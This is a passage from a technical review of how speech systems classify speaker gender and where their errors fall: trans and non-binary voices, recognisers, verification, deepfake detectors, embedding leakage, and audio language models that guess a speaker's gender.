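| Khmer | FLEURS | 99.7 | 99.7 | 69.8 | 99.7 |

MERaLiON-GR beat Vox-Profile on 12 sets, tied on one and lost on two. Its team attributes the losses to recording conditions and speaking styles unlike those in its training data. Its advantage elsewhere probably comes partly from training on Singaporean speech, which includes switching between English and Mandarin, Malay or Tamil.

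The scores don't show which languages are harder, because they depend as much on the dataset as on the language. MERaLiON-GR scored 100% on one English set and 93.9% on another. Common Voice speakers report their own gender and record on their own devices, so wrong labels and poor sound could both lower the scores on that dataset.

The audio language model scored close to 50% on five sets and 36.1% on Vietnamese, which could happen if it gave nearly every clip the same answer. It scored 97.2% on IEMOCAP, possibly because its training data included similar material.

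Receiving the predicted gender improved the model's score on all eight sets. A model that follows the prediction will repeat the classifier's mistakes, but this one did not always follow it. On Thai Common Voice, the prediction was right for 97.9% of clips and the model for 72.9%, so the model contradicted a correct prediction on at least a quarter of them. For Malay, the model scored 57.1% alone and 98.3% with the predictions, although the predictions were only 93.2% accurate. It would have had to correct most of the wrong predictions while leaving nearly all the right ones unchanged, so a reporting error or a different version of the classifier seems more likely.

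Only one of the 15 sets focuses on older people, and none focuses on children or on transgender or non-binary speakers. The paper also has no separate scores for women and men, so either group could account for most of the remaining errors.

The same team ran a harder test on 1,880 recordings in Singapore's four main languages, classifying them in two-second pieces. MERaLiON-GR scored between 90.9% for Malay and 94.7% for Tamil, and Vox-Profile between 86.6% and 90.6%. Another classifier, trained on VoxCeleb2, proposed the gender labels, and native-speaking annotators corrected them. The labels therefore record perceived gender, and annotators may have accepted the classifier's suggestion for some ambiguous voices.

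*AfriSpeech Gender-ID* suggests that training data may affect how well classifiers identify gender in African languages. Of the five public classifiers it compared that had not been trained on African speech, the one trained on English audiobooks did worst, at 91.1%, and the one trained on Common Voice's home recordings did best, at 94.0%. Ewe and Malagasy have no scores because none of their recordings had a usable gender label.

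### Trans and non-binary speakers

Error rates for transgender speakers depend on whether a study counts their gender identity or their perceived gender as correct. Doukhan and colleagues used perceived gender, as did Liebig, Wagner and colleagues (2022) in *An investigation of regression-based prediction of the femininity or masculinity in speech*, a study of German.

| Study | Speakers | Right answer |
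|---|---|---|
| Doukhan and colleagues | 41 French speakers, 21 of them trans women | How often 57 listeners took the voice for a woman's |
| Liebig and colleagues | 86 German speakers, 17 of them transgender | Perceived femininity or masculinity |
| Netzorg and colleagues | 3 trans-feminine voice teachers, using 79 voices | None, as they compared predictions between voices |
| Wong | 66 transmasculine people with recordings | None, as the study tested no classifier |

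In the French study, all 41 speakers read the same short fable. The trans women were in voice therapy, and none had had surgery on their vocal apparatus. The listeners, who did not know that some speakers were transgender, were almost never wrong about the cisgender speakers. For the trans women, 47.6% of answers were "female", 47.4% "male" and 5.0% "I don't know". Listeners took 6.2 seconds on average to answer for the trans women, compared with less than four for the other speakers.

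Doukhan and colleagues gave each voice a femininity percentage, counting each "female" answer as one and each "I don't know" as a half. They ran classifiers on overlapping excerpts of about 1.5 seconds, averaged the results, and converted the average into a predicted percentage. The best version explained 94% of the variation among the trans women (an *R*² of 0.94). Pitch alone explained 49% among the trans women and 89% among the cisgender speakers. The researchers seem to have fitted the conversion to the same 41 people, so the 94% would probably be lower for new voices.

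This result is very good when measured against perceived gender but close to chance when measured against gender identity, because a program that reproduced the listeners' answers exactly would classify these women as male about half the time. That proportion does not apply to trans women in general, since all 21 had therapy supervised by one of the researchers.

The classifier that was most accurate on ordinary French broadcasts, at 98.1%, had an *R*² of 0.92 for the trans women. A classifier with a higher *R*², 0.94, scored 94.2% on the broadcasts. With 21 speakers, the difference in *R*² could be chance, but a standard gender benchmark isn't enough to choose a tool for voice therapy.

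Doukhan and colleagues also describe earlier systems that used other kinds of reference labels. One treated "transgender" as a third category alongside male and female and reached 83% accuracy. Another, an app for practising at home, agreed with speakers' own judgments of their voices 88% of the time.

The voice teachers' recordings show which changes in a voice affect a classifier. Netzorg and colleagues ran two gender classifiers and averaged the probability of "male" over all voices with the same pitch and resonance.

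| Pitch | Resonance | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| High | Low | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Low | High | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| High | High | 0.32 | 0.25 |

Raising resonance alone changed the second classifier's output much more than raising pitch alone did, while the two changes affected the first classifier about equally. A speaker who changes only her pitch may therefore get much the same label as before. The teachers chose their own low, medium and high settings, so the steps in pitch and resonance may not be the same size.

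Wong's corpus gives only indirect evidence about transmasculine speakers. Its speakers' average pitch is typical of men, so most classifiers would probably label most of them male, though the highest voice is in the usual female range. Most participants described their own voices as between male and female. Researchers can register for access to the recordings, so someone could test classifiers on them directly.

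Studies of non-binary voices have measured acoustics, not classifier errors. In the studies summarised by Koutsogiannaki and colleagues that grouped speakers by identity, non-binary speakers' average pitch and formants fell between those of cisgender men and women. One study found that they combined a narrow pitch range, which it treated as masculine, with rising sentence endings, which it treated as feminine. Voices with intermediate pitch and formants are the most likely to get a different label from one clip to the next.

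### Speakers with voice disorders

None of these studies gives an error rate for people with voice disorders, although there are reasons to expect one above average. Doukhan and colleagues point out that a partial laryngectomy, which removes part of the larynx, can cause a very low pitch. A pitch threshold would label a woman with such a voice male. Feng and colleagues use two sex categories throughout but acknowledge that the acoustics of atypical voices do not always fit them. Irregular vibration of the vocal folds can also cause errors in software that measures pitch. Measuring the error rate would require a dataset that records each speaker's diagnosis and gender.

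### Age, accent and emotion

The strongest single model in *Vox-Profile* is built on OpenAI's Whisper, and it makes far more errors when classifying other speaker attributes than when classifying gender.

| Attribute | Categories | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 98.0 | 0.975 |
| Age | 3 | 69.5 | 0.643 |
| Accent, broad | 3 | 92.8 | 0.889 |
| Accent, narrow | 16 | 75.8 | 0.724 |

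Feng and colleagues chose three broad age groups (under 30, 30 to 60 and over 60) because people judge age from a voice only roughly, and because voices change little between about 18 and 60. The boundary at 30 falls within that stable period, which may explain why choosing among the three groups is so hard.

The F1 scores are lower than the accuracies because the model does worse on some categories than others. The difference is largest on VCTK, where accent accuracy was 72.6% but macro-F1 was only 0.423. Finnish speakers of English and people from African countries other than South Africa have no accent category of their own and fall under "Other", because the available datasets include too few of them.

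None of these scores is split by gender, so it is unclear whether age estimates are less accurate for one gender. They could be, because voices age differently in men and women, which is why Feng and colleagues trained the age and sex classifiers together.

The evidence by gender is better for emotion recognition, although the classifiers are weak. The best single model in *Vox-Profile* had a macro-F1 of 0.416. *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition* (Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller, 2026) trained two models to recognise six emotions in CREMA-D, a set of clips by actors. The HuBERT-based model got 69% of the 1,489 test clips right, and the WavLM-based model got 62%.

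The researchers then trained a small network to predict the size of the emotion model's error on each clip. Its inputs were the speaker's sex, age group, race and ethnicity, plus 100 numbers from the speech embedding. The network's weight for sex estimates how much being male or female adds to the error, with a positive weight meaning larger errors for men and a negative one larger errors for women.

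| Emotion | HuBERT | WavLM |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Fear | 0.055 | 0.071 |
| Anger | −0.004 | −0.025 |
| Disgust | −0.027 | −0.023 |
| Neutral | −0.057 | −0.058 |
| Sadness | −0.068 | −0.073 |

The weights averaged 0.007 for HuBERT and 0.012 for WavLM, so an overall comparison of men and women could miss the differences almost entirely. The two weights for happiness were the largest in the study. No weight for age, race or ethnicity exceeded 0.08.

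These weights are not error rates, and as estimates of bias they may miss part of the effect of gender, because the embedding numbers probably carry information about gender too. The researchers also split the clips by emotion and not by actor, so the same actors probably appear in both the training and test sets.

*ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026) tested emotion recognition in recent speech language models and found no consistent direction in the gender gap either. The size of a model's gap could vary by language. The models were generally most accurate in English and least accurate in Japanese. Combining speech with another type of input often made models more accurate but widened the gender gap in some.

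The labels may contribute to these gaps. Lin and colleagues list the subjectivity of emotion labels among the sources of bias in speech technology. If annotators label men's voices as angry more readily than women's, a classifier trained on those labels will learn the same bias and score well when tested against them.

### Why errors concentrate on some speakers

Overlap between men's and women's voices explains some errors, but people can often classify voices that software gets wrong. In *Moving towards non-binary gender Identification via analysis of system errors*, Ellis, Goetze and Christensen (2023) collected all 408 clips that a classifier with 99.29% accuracy had misclassified, out of roughly 57,000. They mixed these with 100 correctly classified clips and asked 18 people to place each voice on a scale from male to female.

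Listeners' ratings of the misclassified clips fell on the same side as the label 94.5% of the time. Most of these voices therefore contained enough information for a person to identify the labeled gender, but the classifier failed to use it. For ten clips, every rating contradicted the label, so the label was probably wrong. Listeners sometimes placed a voice exactly in the middle of the scale with complete confidence, meaning they were sure it sounded neither male nor female.

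The study's Fleiss' kappa on the misclassified clips was only 0.096, which seems to contradict the 94.5%. Kappa measures agreement between raters, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Both figures could be right if nearly all of those clips had the same label, because kappa is low when almost every answer is identical. Ellis and colleagues do not give the number of clips with each label.

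A group that is rare in the training data has little influence on what a classifier learns. Transgender and non-binary speakers are about 0.03% of contributors to the English part of Common Voice. If they supplied the same share of the clips, a network could misclassify all of their clips and lose only 0.03 percentage points of training accuracy.

Rarity does not always lead to worse results, though. In *No-Shot Text-to-Speech*, Francis, Netzorg and colleagues (2026) tested six speech generators that copy a voice from a sample, comparing transgender and other gender-expansive speakers with a second group. Human listeners judged that two generators copied the gender-expansive voices less faithfully and three copied them more faithfully. Automatic similarity scores often differed from the listeners' judgments, so an audit that relied on software alone could have reached the wrong conclusion.

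The recording channel can also affect one gender more than another. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that telephone codecs, which compress speech for transmission, degrade women's voices more than men's. Traditional phone lines carry only about 300 to 3,400 Hz, which removes the fundamental frequency of nearly every adult voice, so software has to infer the pitch from the spacing of the higher frequencies. Phonexia's product documentation, *Gender Identification*, describes the technology as independent of language and channel. It lists filtering calls by the speaker's gender as one use, so buyers have reason to ask for test results on phone calls.

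Recording equipment can also distort a comparison between groups. Doukhan and colleagues recorded all of their trans women speakers in a hospital, but recorded some of the cisgender speakers in a laboratory with a different device. Part of the difference in results between the two groups could therefore come from the recording conditions.

Other errors come from the limited set of labels a classifier can give. *Beyond the binary* argues that gender classifiers assign a gender and cannot recognise one, which makes errors predictable for people their categories leave out. One of the five public models in the *AfriSpeech Gender-ID* comparison can answer "child" as well as "male" and "female". To compare it with the others, the evaluators ignored the "child" score and used the higher of the other two, so a child's clip would have received an adult label even if the model had identified it correctly.

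## Gender gaps in other speech systems

Speech recognisers, speaker verification systems and synthetic-speech detectors are not designed to identify a speaker's gender, but all three can make more errors on one gender than the other. The literature review in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that most studies of gender gaps in speech recognition found higher word error rates for women, and that researchers have linked this to a shortage of women in the training data. If that is the cause, balancing the data should close the gap, and several teams have tested this by training the same system on different mixtures of voices. Others have tested whether the gender information in a model's embeddings predicts who gets more errors.

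### Gender shares in speech recognition data

In *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data*, Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2021) trained speech recognisers on three versions of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. Each version had 3,816 books, with women reading 30%, 50% or 70% of them. They trained two more models, one only on men's recordings and one only on women's, with 2,671 books each. They tested all five models on the same 87 books, read by 40 people who were not in the training data.

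| Books read by women | Women's word error rate (%) | Men's word error rate (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| 30% | 10.9 | 8.3 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 11.0 | 9.1 | 1.9 |
| 70% | 9.6 | 8.3 | 1.3 |
| All | 10.9 | 12.7 | −1.8 |

Raising the share of training books read by women from 30% to 70% halved the gap in error rates without raising the error rate for men. But even at 70%, the error rate was still higher for women, and equal shares left a gap of about two points. Only the model trained solely on women did better on women than on men, and that difference was not statistically significant.

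Garnerin and colleagues also built two more balanced training sets, changing only which men and women they picked. One gave an overall error rate of 9.3% and the other 7.7%, a significant difference. Across all three balanced sets, the rate ranged from 7.7% to 10.2%, compared with 9.0% to 10.2% when the gender share changed, so the choice of individual speakers affected overall error more than gender balance did. The gender gap varied less, from 1.5 to 2.1 points across the three balanced sets, so its fall from 2.6 to 1.3 points is probably more than noise.

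ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, ran a similar experiment on the small version of Whisper, a model already trained to transcribe speech. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on eleven sets of 2,671 LibriSpeech recordings, with the share of women rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and tested it on 33 other readers.

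Before fine-tuning, Whisper had error rates of 11.7% for women and 9.1% for men. Fine-tuning on men alone lowered these to 8.5% and 8.4%, nearly closing the gap. In nine of the other ten gender mixtures, men had higher error rates than women. Women's advantage was only weakly correlated with their share of the data (about 0.36 across the eleven fine-tuned models). It was 1.5 points with 10% women and 0.1 with 60%. Whisper's original training data probably already included many women, which would explain why a small change in the last stage of training had so little effect.

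The set with 70% women gave the lowest overall error rate, 7.6%, and ElGhazaly and colleagues suggest that 60–70% women is the best range. One training run per mixture is weak evidence for this, since the set with 80% women gave 9.9%. They also suggest that a wide range of pitches in the training data matters more than the gender ratio. This is plausible, but the all-male set, which had the fewest high voices, did slightly better overall than the balanced one.

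### Balanced data for speaker recognition

Fenu, Marras and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Voice Biometrics*, compared two training sets for speaker verification, both drawn from English Common Voice recordings. The unbalanced set had 6,146 speakers, of whom 18% were women. The balanced set had 155 speakers from each of four groups: women under 40, men under 40, women 40 or over, and men 40 or over. The team trained three neural networks on each set and tested them on 100 other people, 25 from each group.

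The balanced set had only a tenth of the speakers, but accuracy did not drop. On same-gender pairs, the equal error rate stayed at 11% for two of the networks and fell from 13% to 10% for the third.

Balancing also narrowed most of the differences between men and women. Fenu and colleagues measured how often the system accepted anybody, how often it accepted the right person and how often it accepted an impostor. But with a threshold that let in 1% of impostors, balancing did not narrow the gap in false acceptances for two of the three networks. This exception matters because a bank would choose a strict threshold, and a false acceptance lets someone else into the account. The gaps were generally widest near the thresholds that people would use in practice.

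### Detectors of synthetic speech

Earlier studies of synthetic-speech detectors disagreed about whether the detectors performed worse on men or women. Results from *DeepFense* (2026), a toolkit for building and comparing these detectors, suggest that the gender balance of the training data may be part of the reason. Its detectors usually had higher equal error rates for women, but when trained on CodecFake, a corpus with about 81% female recordings, all five detectors did worse on men. Corpora also differ in other ways, including the methods used to make the fakes, so gender balance may not explain the reversal.

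In *What You Train Is What You Get*, Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026) kept the corpus fixed and varied only the mixture of male and female recordings used for training. The corpus, ASVspoof5, contains 32 ways of faking a voice, called attacks. For each attack, they trained detectors on nine mixtures. Some detectors received a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, and others received embeddings from WavLM.

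The gender with less training data had more errors for 31 of the 32 attacks, whichever gender that was. The table gives the average size of the gender gap in equal error rate, in percentage points, for the attack each detector trained on and for the other 31.

| Training data | Spectrogram, same attack | WavLM, same attack | Spectrogram, new attacks | WavLM, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | 0.635 | 1.917 | 0.944 | 1.591 |
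| Men only | 0.621 | 2.276 | 0.800 | 1.963 |
| Both, balanced | 0.063 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 1.491 |

Fursule and colleagues conclude that balancing reduces the gap for spectrograms but leaves it "largely intact" for WavLM. That holds for new attacks, where balancing cut the women-only detector's gap by only 6%, but on familiar attacks it cut the gap by 86%. The new attacks are a poor test of small differences because every detector had an equal error rate of at least 30% on them, which is too high to be of much use.

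Whether WavLM is the more biased of the two also depends on how one measures the gap. After balancing, its gap is about four times larger in percentage points, but its error rate is 2.2%, compared with 0.1% for the spectrogram detectors. Relative to those error rates, the gap is about 12% for WavLM and 50% for the spectrogram detectors. The researchers chose the absolute measure because a ratio becomes unreliable when errors are close to zero. They attribute WavLM's behaviour to its pretraining on 94,000 hours of speech, during which it learned to represent gender, and argue that balanced data at the last stage cannot undo this.

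WavLM's gender gap on familiar attacks shrank as more male recordings were added to the training data. With all the female recordings and 25%, 50% or 75% of the male ones, the error rate was 1.94, 1.04 and 0.44 points higher for men than for women. The fully balanced detectors had an even smaller gap but higher error rates, at 2.2% for both genders, compared with 1.1% for women and 1.6% for men with the 75% mixture. More data should not make a detector worse, so something other than the gender mixture probably differed between these runs.

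Two features of the study limit how far its numbers apply elsewhere. The researchers split ASVspoof5 by recording and expect that many test speakers also appear in the training data. The gap also depends heavily on how the fake speech was generated. For one speech generator, YourTTS, the gap averaged 6.76 points when the generator was pretrained and 0.03 when it was trained from scratch.

### Why moving a threshold leaves the gap in place

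Fursule and colleagues also tried to repair the WavLM detectors without retraining them. A detector gives each recording a score and calls it fake if the score is above a threshold. They compared one shared threshold with five ways of setting a separate threshold for each gender, including one that used the test answers. The gender gap in equal error rate, averaged over the nine mixtures, was 1.317 points in all six cases.

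No experiment could have come out differently. For a group of speakers *g*, let *F*(*t*) be the share of real recordings that score above a threshold *t* (false alarms), and *M*(*t*) the share of fakes that score below it (misses). As *t* rises, *F* falls and *M* grows. The group's equal error rate is the value at which they meet:

EER = *F*(*t*\*) = *M*(*t*\*)

The evaluator finds *t*\* by searching every possible threshold. The formula doesn't use the threshold that a company sets in its product, so changing that threshold cannot change either group's equal error rate or the difference between them. Only new scores that better separate real recordings from fakes can change these values.

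Suppose real voices score 0 on average, fake female voices 4 and fake male voices 3.6, all with a standard deviation of 1. The equal error rate is then 2.3% for women, at a threshold of 2, and 3.6% for men, at a threshold of 1.8.

| Threshold for men | Real men flagged as fake (%) | Fake men missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2.0 | 2.3 | 5.5 |

Either error can match the women's 2.3%, but not both at once, because the detector separates real and fake men less well.

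Separate thresholds help when a detector tells real speech from fake equally well for both genders but gives one gender higher scores. *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports signs of this in two detectors trained on balanced data. In both, the best threshold was higher for women than for men, and a shared threshold put women at a disadvantage. False alarm rates for the two genders differed by 5.0 points in one detector and 5.7 in the other.

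In experiments by Fursule and colleagues, thresholds set to equalise false alarms between genders cut that gap from 1.5 points to almost nothing, but the gap in the share of fakes caught grew from 1.2 to 3.0 points. Thresholds set on one attack also flagged more than 70% of real speakers as fake when applied to another. As with speaker verification, the system would need to know a speaker's gender before choosing a threshold.

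### Balancing by measured voice instead of gender

A training set with equal numbers of men and women can still have few low-voiced women or high-voiced men. In the master's dissertation *Impact of Vocal Traits Distribution on Speech Applications' Performance and Bias*, Almeida (2021) proposes balancing training sets by vocal traits such as pitch. Companies that collect speech online can measure the pitch of a recording, but they cannot easily check the gender a contributor reports.

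Almeida tested pitch and spectral centroid, the energy-weighted average frequency of a sound, which listeners hear as brightness. When a program grouped speakers by nine vocal measurements, the groups differed mainly in spectral centroid and a related measure, spectral spread, and did not match the speakers' genders.

The data came from a pool of 586 hours of English Common Voice recordings in which 80% of the speakers were men. Almeida divided the range of each measurement into bands of equal width and took the same number of hours from each band. The number of bands has to be small because there are few recordings of unusual voices. With nine pitch bands, each needed 22 hours of recordings, but the band with the least data had less than one hour.

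Almeida then trained DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recogniser, on 100 and 200 hours of audio selected in each way. The last column is women's error rate minus men's, averaged over the two training set sizes.

| How the training data was selected | Word error rate, 100 hours (%) | Word error rate, 200 hours (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.5 | 48.0 | 0.9 |
| Equal hours from each gender | 55.4 | 49.1 | −2.8 |
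| Two pitch bands | 55.6 | 47.8 | −0.6 |
| Three pitch bands | 54.9 | 47.1 | −0.7 |
| Two centroid bands | 55.5 | 50.6 | −0.1 |
| Three centroid bands | 53.8 | 47.0 | 0.1 |

Balancing by gender reversed the gap, leaving men with more errors than women. Almeida attributes this to the pool having four times as many men, with more varied voices, so the same number of hours covered the women more fully. Using three bands of spectral centroid instead gave the smallest errors at 200 hours and almost no gender gap.

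The improvement in accuracy is uncertain. Almeida found that the random set and the set with two centroid bands were very similar, with no significant difference in pitch or recordings per speaker. Yet the two-band model was 3.0 points better than the random one at 100 hours and 2.6 points worse at 200. If nearly the same data can produce differences that large, the two-point advantage of three bands over gender balancing could be luck. All the models also got about half the words wrong. The spectral centroid depends on the microphone as well as the voice, so balancing by it may have evened out differences in the contributors' equipment.

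The gaps may persist even when a dataset is balanced on both gender and pitch. In *VoxAnon*, Dufour, Magron and Rouvier (2026) balanced recordings from VoxCeleb on gender, pitch, age and accent to study speech anonymisation, which disguises a speaker's voice while keeping the words. Software could still identify disguised speakers from some groups more easily than others, and the differences were mostly related to accent and pitch.

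Other methods also avoid collecting more recordings by gender. *No Pitch Left Behind* (2023) makes up for a shortage of female voices by altering the pitch of existing recordings. Meta's *Improving Fairness and Robustness in Speech Recognition* describes an algorithm that clusters recordings by how they sound, without using speakers' demographic details.

### Gender information inside Whisper

Attanasio and colleagues audited Whisper and SeamlessM4T in 19 languages and found gender gaps, some favouring men and others women. On average, both recognisers did better on women in two of the three datasets, FLEURS (read sentences) and VoxPopuli (parliamentary speech). The gaps were widest in the third, Common Voice. The recognisers usually did worse on speakers who had chosen "other" as their gender than on men. SeamlessM4T's error rate for these speakers was 39% higher than for men in English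 and 53% higher in Catalan, though Whisper showed no difference in English and the group was very small in every language.

Differences between men and women in pitch, loudness and speaking rate did not explain the gaps. Together, these features accounted for an average of 24% of the variation in the gap, which is close to what three irrelevant features would explain by chance among so few languages. The kinds of words people used did not explain the gaps either.

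They then trained a probe for each language in Common Voice to tell men from women using the output of Whisper's encoder, the part that turns sound into embeddings. The correlation between the probe's score and the gap was −0.65, meaning that women tended to have fewer errors relative to men in languages where the probe separated the genders more easily. The probe's score had almost no correlation with either gender's error rate on its own.

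Across the 19 languages, that correlation has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.85 to −0.28, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But it comes from one model on one dataset, and another factor could explain it. For example, if Whisper's training data had more female speakers in some languages, that could have improved both its transcripts of women and its representation of gender.

Attanasio and colleagues suggest that developers might reduce gender gaps by making gender harder to extract, and cite work by Krishnan and colleagues (2024) on erasing gender information from speech recognisers. In Attanasio and colleagues' own results, however, women tended to have more errors relative to men where gender was harder to extract. If that relationship is causal, making gender harder to extract might shrink the gap in languages where men currently do worse, but it would widen the gap where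 women do.

### The leakage theorem

Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, argue that gender gaps depend more on how a model arranges voice information than on whether it has any. An embedding is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Some directions in that space encode the words, and others encode the voice. A program that reads the words from the embedding picks up nothing from the voice if the two sets of directions are at right angles, but if they overlap, some of the difference between two voices gets into its output.

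In the simplest case there is one word direction and one voice direction, with an angle θ between them. Two groups whose embeddings are a distance δ apart along the voice direction will differ by δ cos θ along the word direction. With *m* directions of each kind, there are *m* such angles, and the aggregate leakage is the average of their squared cosines:

Λ = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₘ)/*m*

Leakage is 0 when the two sets are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. Shamsaie and Modarressi use eight directions of each kind.

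The theorem concerns a linear probe, whose weights pick out one direction in that space. Let *D* be the difference between two groups' average probe outputs, and let ρ² be the share of the probe that lies along the word directions. Averaged over many random probes and group differences, the square of *D* satisfies

average of *D*² ≥ ρ²δ²Λ/*m*

To see why, take a probe that lies entirely along the word directions, so that ρ is 1. On average, each of the *m* word directions gets 1/*m* of the probe, and each voice direction gets 1/*m* of the squared difference δ². Multiplying these shares by the sum of the squared cosines, *m*Λ, gives δ²Λ/*m*. Any part of the probe outside the word directions can only add to this average.

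At ρ = 1, a leakage of 0.56 with eight directions gives a typical output difference of about 0.26δ, and a leakage of 0.29 gives 0.19δ.

A second result covers the worst case, in which two groups differ along exactly the voice direction that overlaps most with the words. Here ℓ is the cosine of the angle between that voice direction and the matching word direction. If ρ² + ℓ² is greater than 1, every probe with an alignment of at least ρ to that word direction will produce a difference between the groups.

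The proof assumes that an embedding is a sum of separate contributions from words, voice and speaking style, plus noise. This would be false for a model that represents a word differently depending on the speaker's accent. The average also covers all possible voice differences, but men and women differ in particular ways, which may leak more or less than average. Most importantly, *D* is a difference in a probe's average output, which need not cause any transcription errors because a large network after the encoder could correct for it.

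### Measuring and repairing leakage

To measure leakage, Shamsaie and Modarressi needed recordings of the same words in every kind of voice. They generated 28,800 clips with a Google speech synthesiser, combining 120 texts, ten speaking styles and 24 voices that varied in gender, age and accent. They tested ten encoders. The table shows five of them, along with two that the researchers repaired.

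| Encoder | Voice information | Leakage | Accent gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.091 | 0.035 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.089 | 0.031 |
| WavTokenizer | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.078 | 0.047 |
| emotion2vec | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.055 | 0.052 |
| WavLM Large | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.041 | 0.036 |
| Whisper large-v3, repaired | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.031 | 0.015 |
| WavLM Large, repaired | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.019 | 0.013 |

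Voice information measures how well the embedding distinguishes the 24 voices, on a scale from 0 to 1. The accent gap is the difference between accents in how well the embedding represents the words, and the gender gap is the difference between men and women in how well it represents speaking style.

Leakage had a correlation of 0.93 with the average output difference that the theorem describes. Shamsaie and Modarressi argue that this result is not a tautology because they measured the two quantities separately. But they measured the output difference with thousands of random probes and random group differences, which is very close to the setting of the proof, so the high correlation is unsurprising.

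Gaps between real categories of voice are a better test. Based on the published figures, leakage across the ten original encoders correlates at about 0.94 with the accent gap but about −0.43 with the gender gap. Ten encoders are too few to say that leakage reduces the gender gap, but there is no sign that it increases it. The two gaps measure different things, and the theorem is about words, so it hardly applies to a gap in speaking style.

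All the voices came from one synthesiser, so some of the differences could be artefacts of how it imitates an accent or an older speaker. As a check, the researchers ranked the encoders again on 60 hours of real conversation and got nearly the same order. In a separate test of two commercial voice assistants, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 recognised speaking styles 6.2 points better in the female voices, and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live did so by 5.1 points.

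The repair method, ORCA, adds a small network on top of an encoder without changing the encoder. One part of the network learns to recognise the text, another the voice and a third the speaking style. During training, a penalty pushes the three sets of directions towards right angles, and every batch contains all 24 voices equally often. In WavLM, this cut leakage from 0.29 to 0.08 and the gender gap from 0.036 to 0.013. On the real recordings in CREMA-D, the difference between men and women in emotion recognition fell from 4.4 points to 1.8.

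Balanced batches still helped narrow the accent gap, which fell from 0.041 to 0.019 with them but only to 0.029 without them. Leakage in WavLM was almost as low without them, at 0.10.

### Do the two results agree?

Attanasio and colleagues found that women did relatively better where gender was easier to extract, while Shamsaie and Modarressi link larger gaps to voice information that overlaps with the words. Both results can hold, because a model can represent gender clearly and still keep it separate from the words. The ten encoders partly fit this pattern, since those with more voice information tended to have less leakage (a correlation of about −0.66).

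However, the two studies measure different things, so neither confirms the other. One compares transcription errors across languages within a single recogniser, and the other compares properties of embeddings across encoders on synthetic English. Neither shows that the amount of gender information in a model predicts the size of its gender gap. A developer who finds that a probe can identify gender with 95% accuracy therefore learns very little about whether the system transcribes women badly.

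### What removing gender information costs

Adversarial training is a common way to remove gender information from an embedding. A second network learns to predict the speaker's gender from the embedding, while the main model learns to make those predictions fail. Fursule and colleagues cite research on speaker verification in which this method reduced gender gaps but also lowered overall accuracy.

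A loss of accuracy is not surprising, since gender helps distinguish speakers. If removing gender information made every impostor as hard to reject as one of the same gender, men and women might have equal error rates, but the false acceptance rate in the earlier verification example would rise from 2.1% to 4% on an even mixture of impostors.

ORCA avoids this problem by separating the information instead of deleting it. The repaired encoders represented words, voices and styles at least as well as before. However, the repair does not improve privacy, since the voice is slightly easier to identify in the repaired embeddings than in the originals. It also leaves Whisper's transcripts unchanged, because the added network sits beside the part that produces the text, so any gap between women's and men's word error rates in Whisper would remain.

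## How audio language models assign gender

People run gender classifiers specifically to label gender, but an audio language model can assign a gender while doing another task. A voicemail summary has to refer to the caller, and the model may write "he" or "she". If a user asks for a description of the speaker, the reply may begin "a woman in her thirties". In both cases, the user didn't ask for the speaker's gender and may not notice that the model guessed it. The guess can also affect answers that never mention gender, such as which job or hobby would suit the speaker.

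### Gender as a by-product

*Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* reports how often six models also stated the speakers' gender and accent when asked whether two VoxCeleb clips came from the same person.

| Model | Replies stating a gender (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Replies stating an accent (%) | Accent accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.8 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 99.4 | 97.3 | 82.9 | 82.7 |
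| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.8 | 92.2 | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 99.9 | 91.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 55.7 | 77.3 | 48.0 | 59.1 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Four of the models stated a gender in almost every reply and were right more than 90% of the time, while Kimi-Audio never stated one. The accent scores are less impressive than they look because the researchers used nationality as the correct answer and 64% of the speakers are American. A model that always answered "American" would score 64%.

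The researchers call these descriptions "unprompted", but their prompt asked for each speaker's characteristics and listed gender first, so the figures show what models write after a hint. The models also seem to have relied on these traits to tell people apart. GPT-4o Audio had an equal error rate of 22% on random pairs and 39% on list H, where both speakers always share a gender and nationality.

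In *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods*, Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher (2026) tested whether three models assign gender without being asked. They prompted the models to describe a speaker's voice, including the age but not the gender, and checked which pronouns the replies used. They left out recordings whose words contained a gendered pronoun. Qwen3-Omni and Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni usually used the pronoun that matched the speaker's label. Qwen2-Audio tended to avoid pronouns for women.

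Models add gender much less often when the task keeps the text in the first person. In *Voice or Stereotype?*, five models paraphrased and translated first-person passages. Only 5% of the paraphrases and none of the translations contained a gendered pronoun for the speaker. All of those paraphrases were in Mandarin, where "he" and "she" sound the same but have different written characters.

### When the topic contradicts the voice

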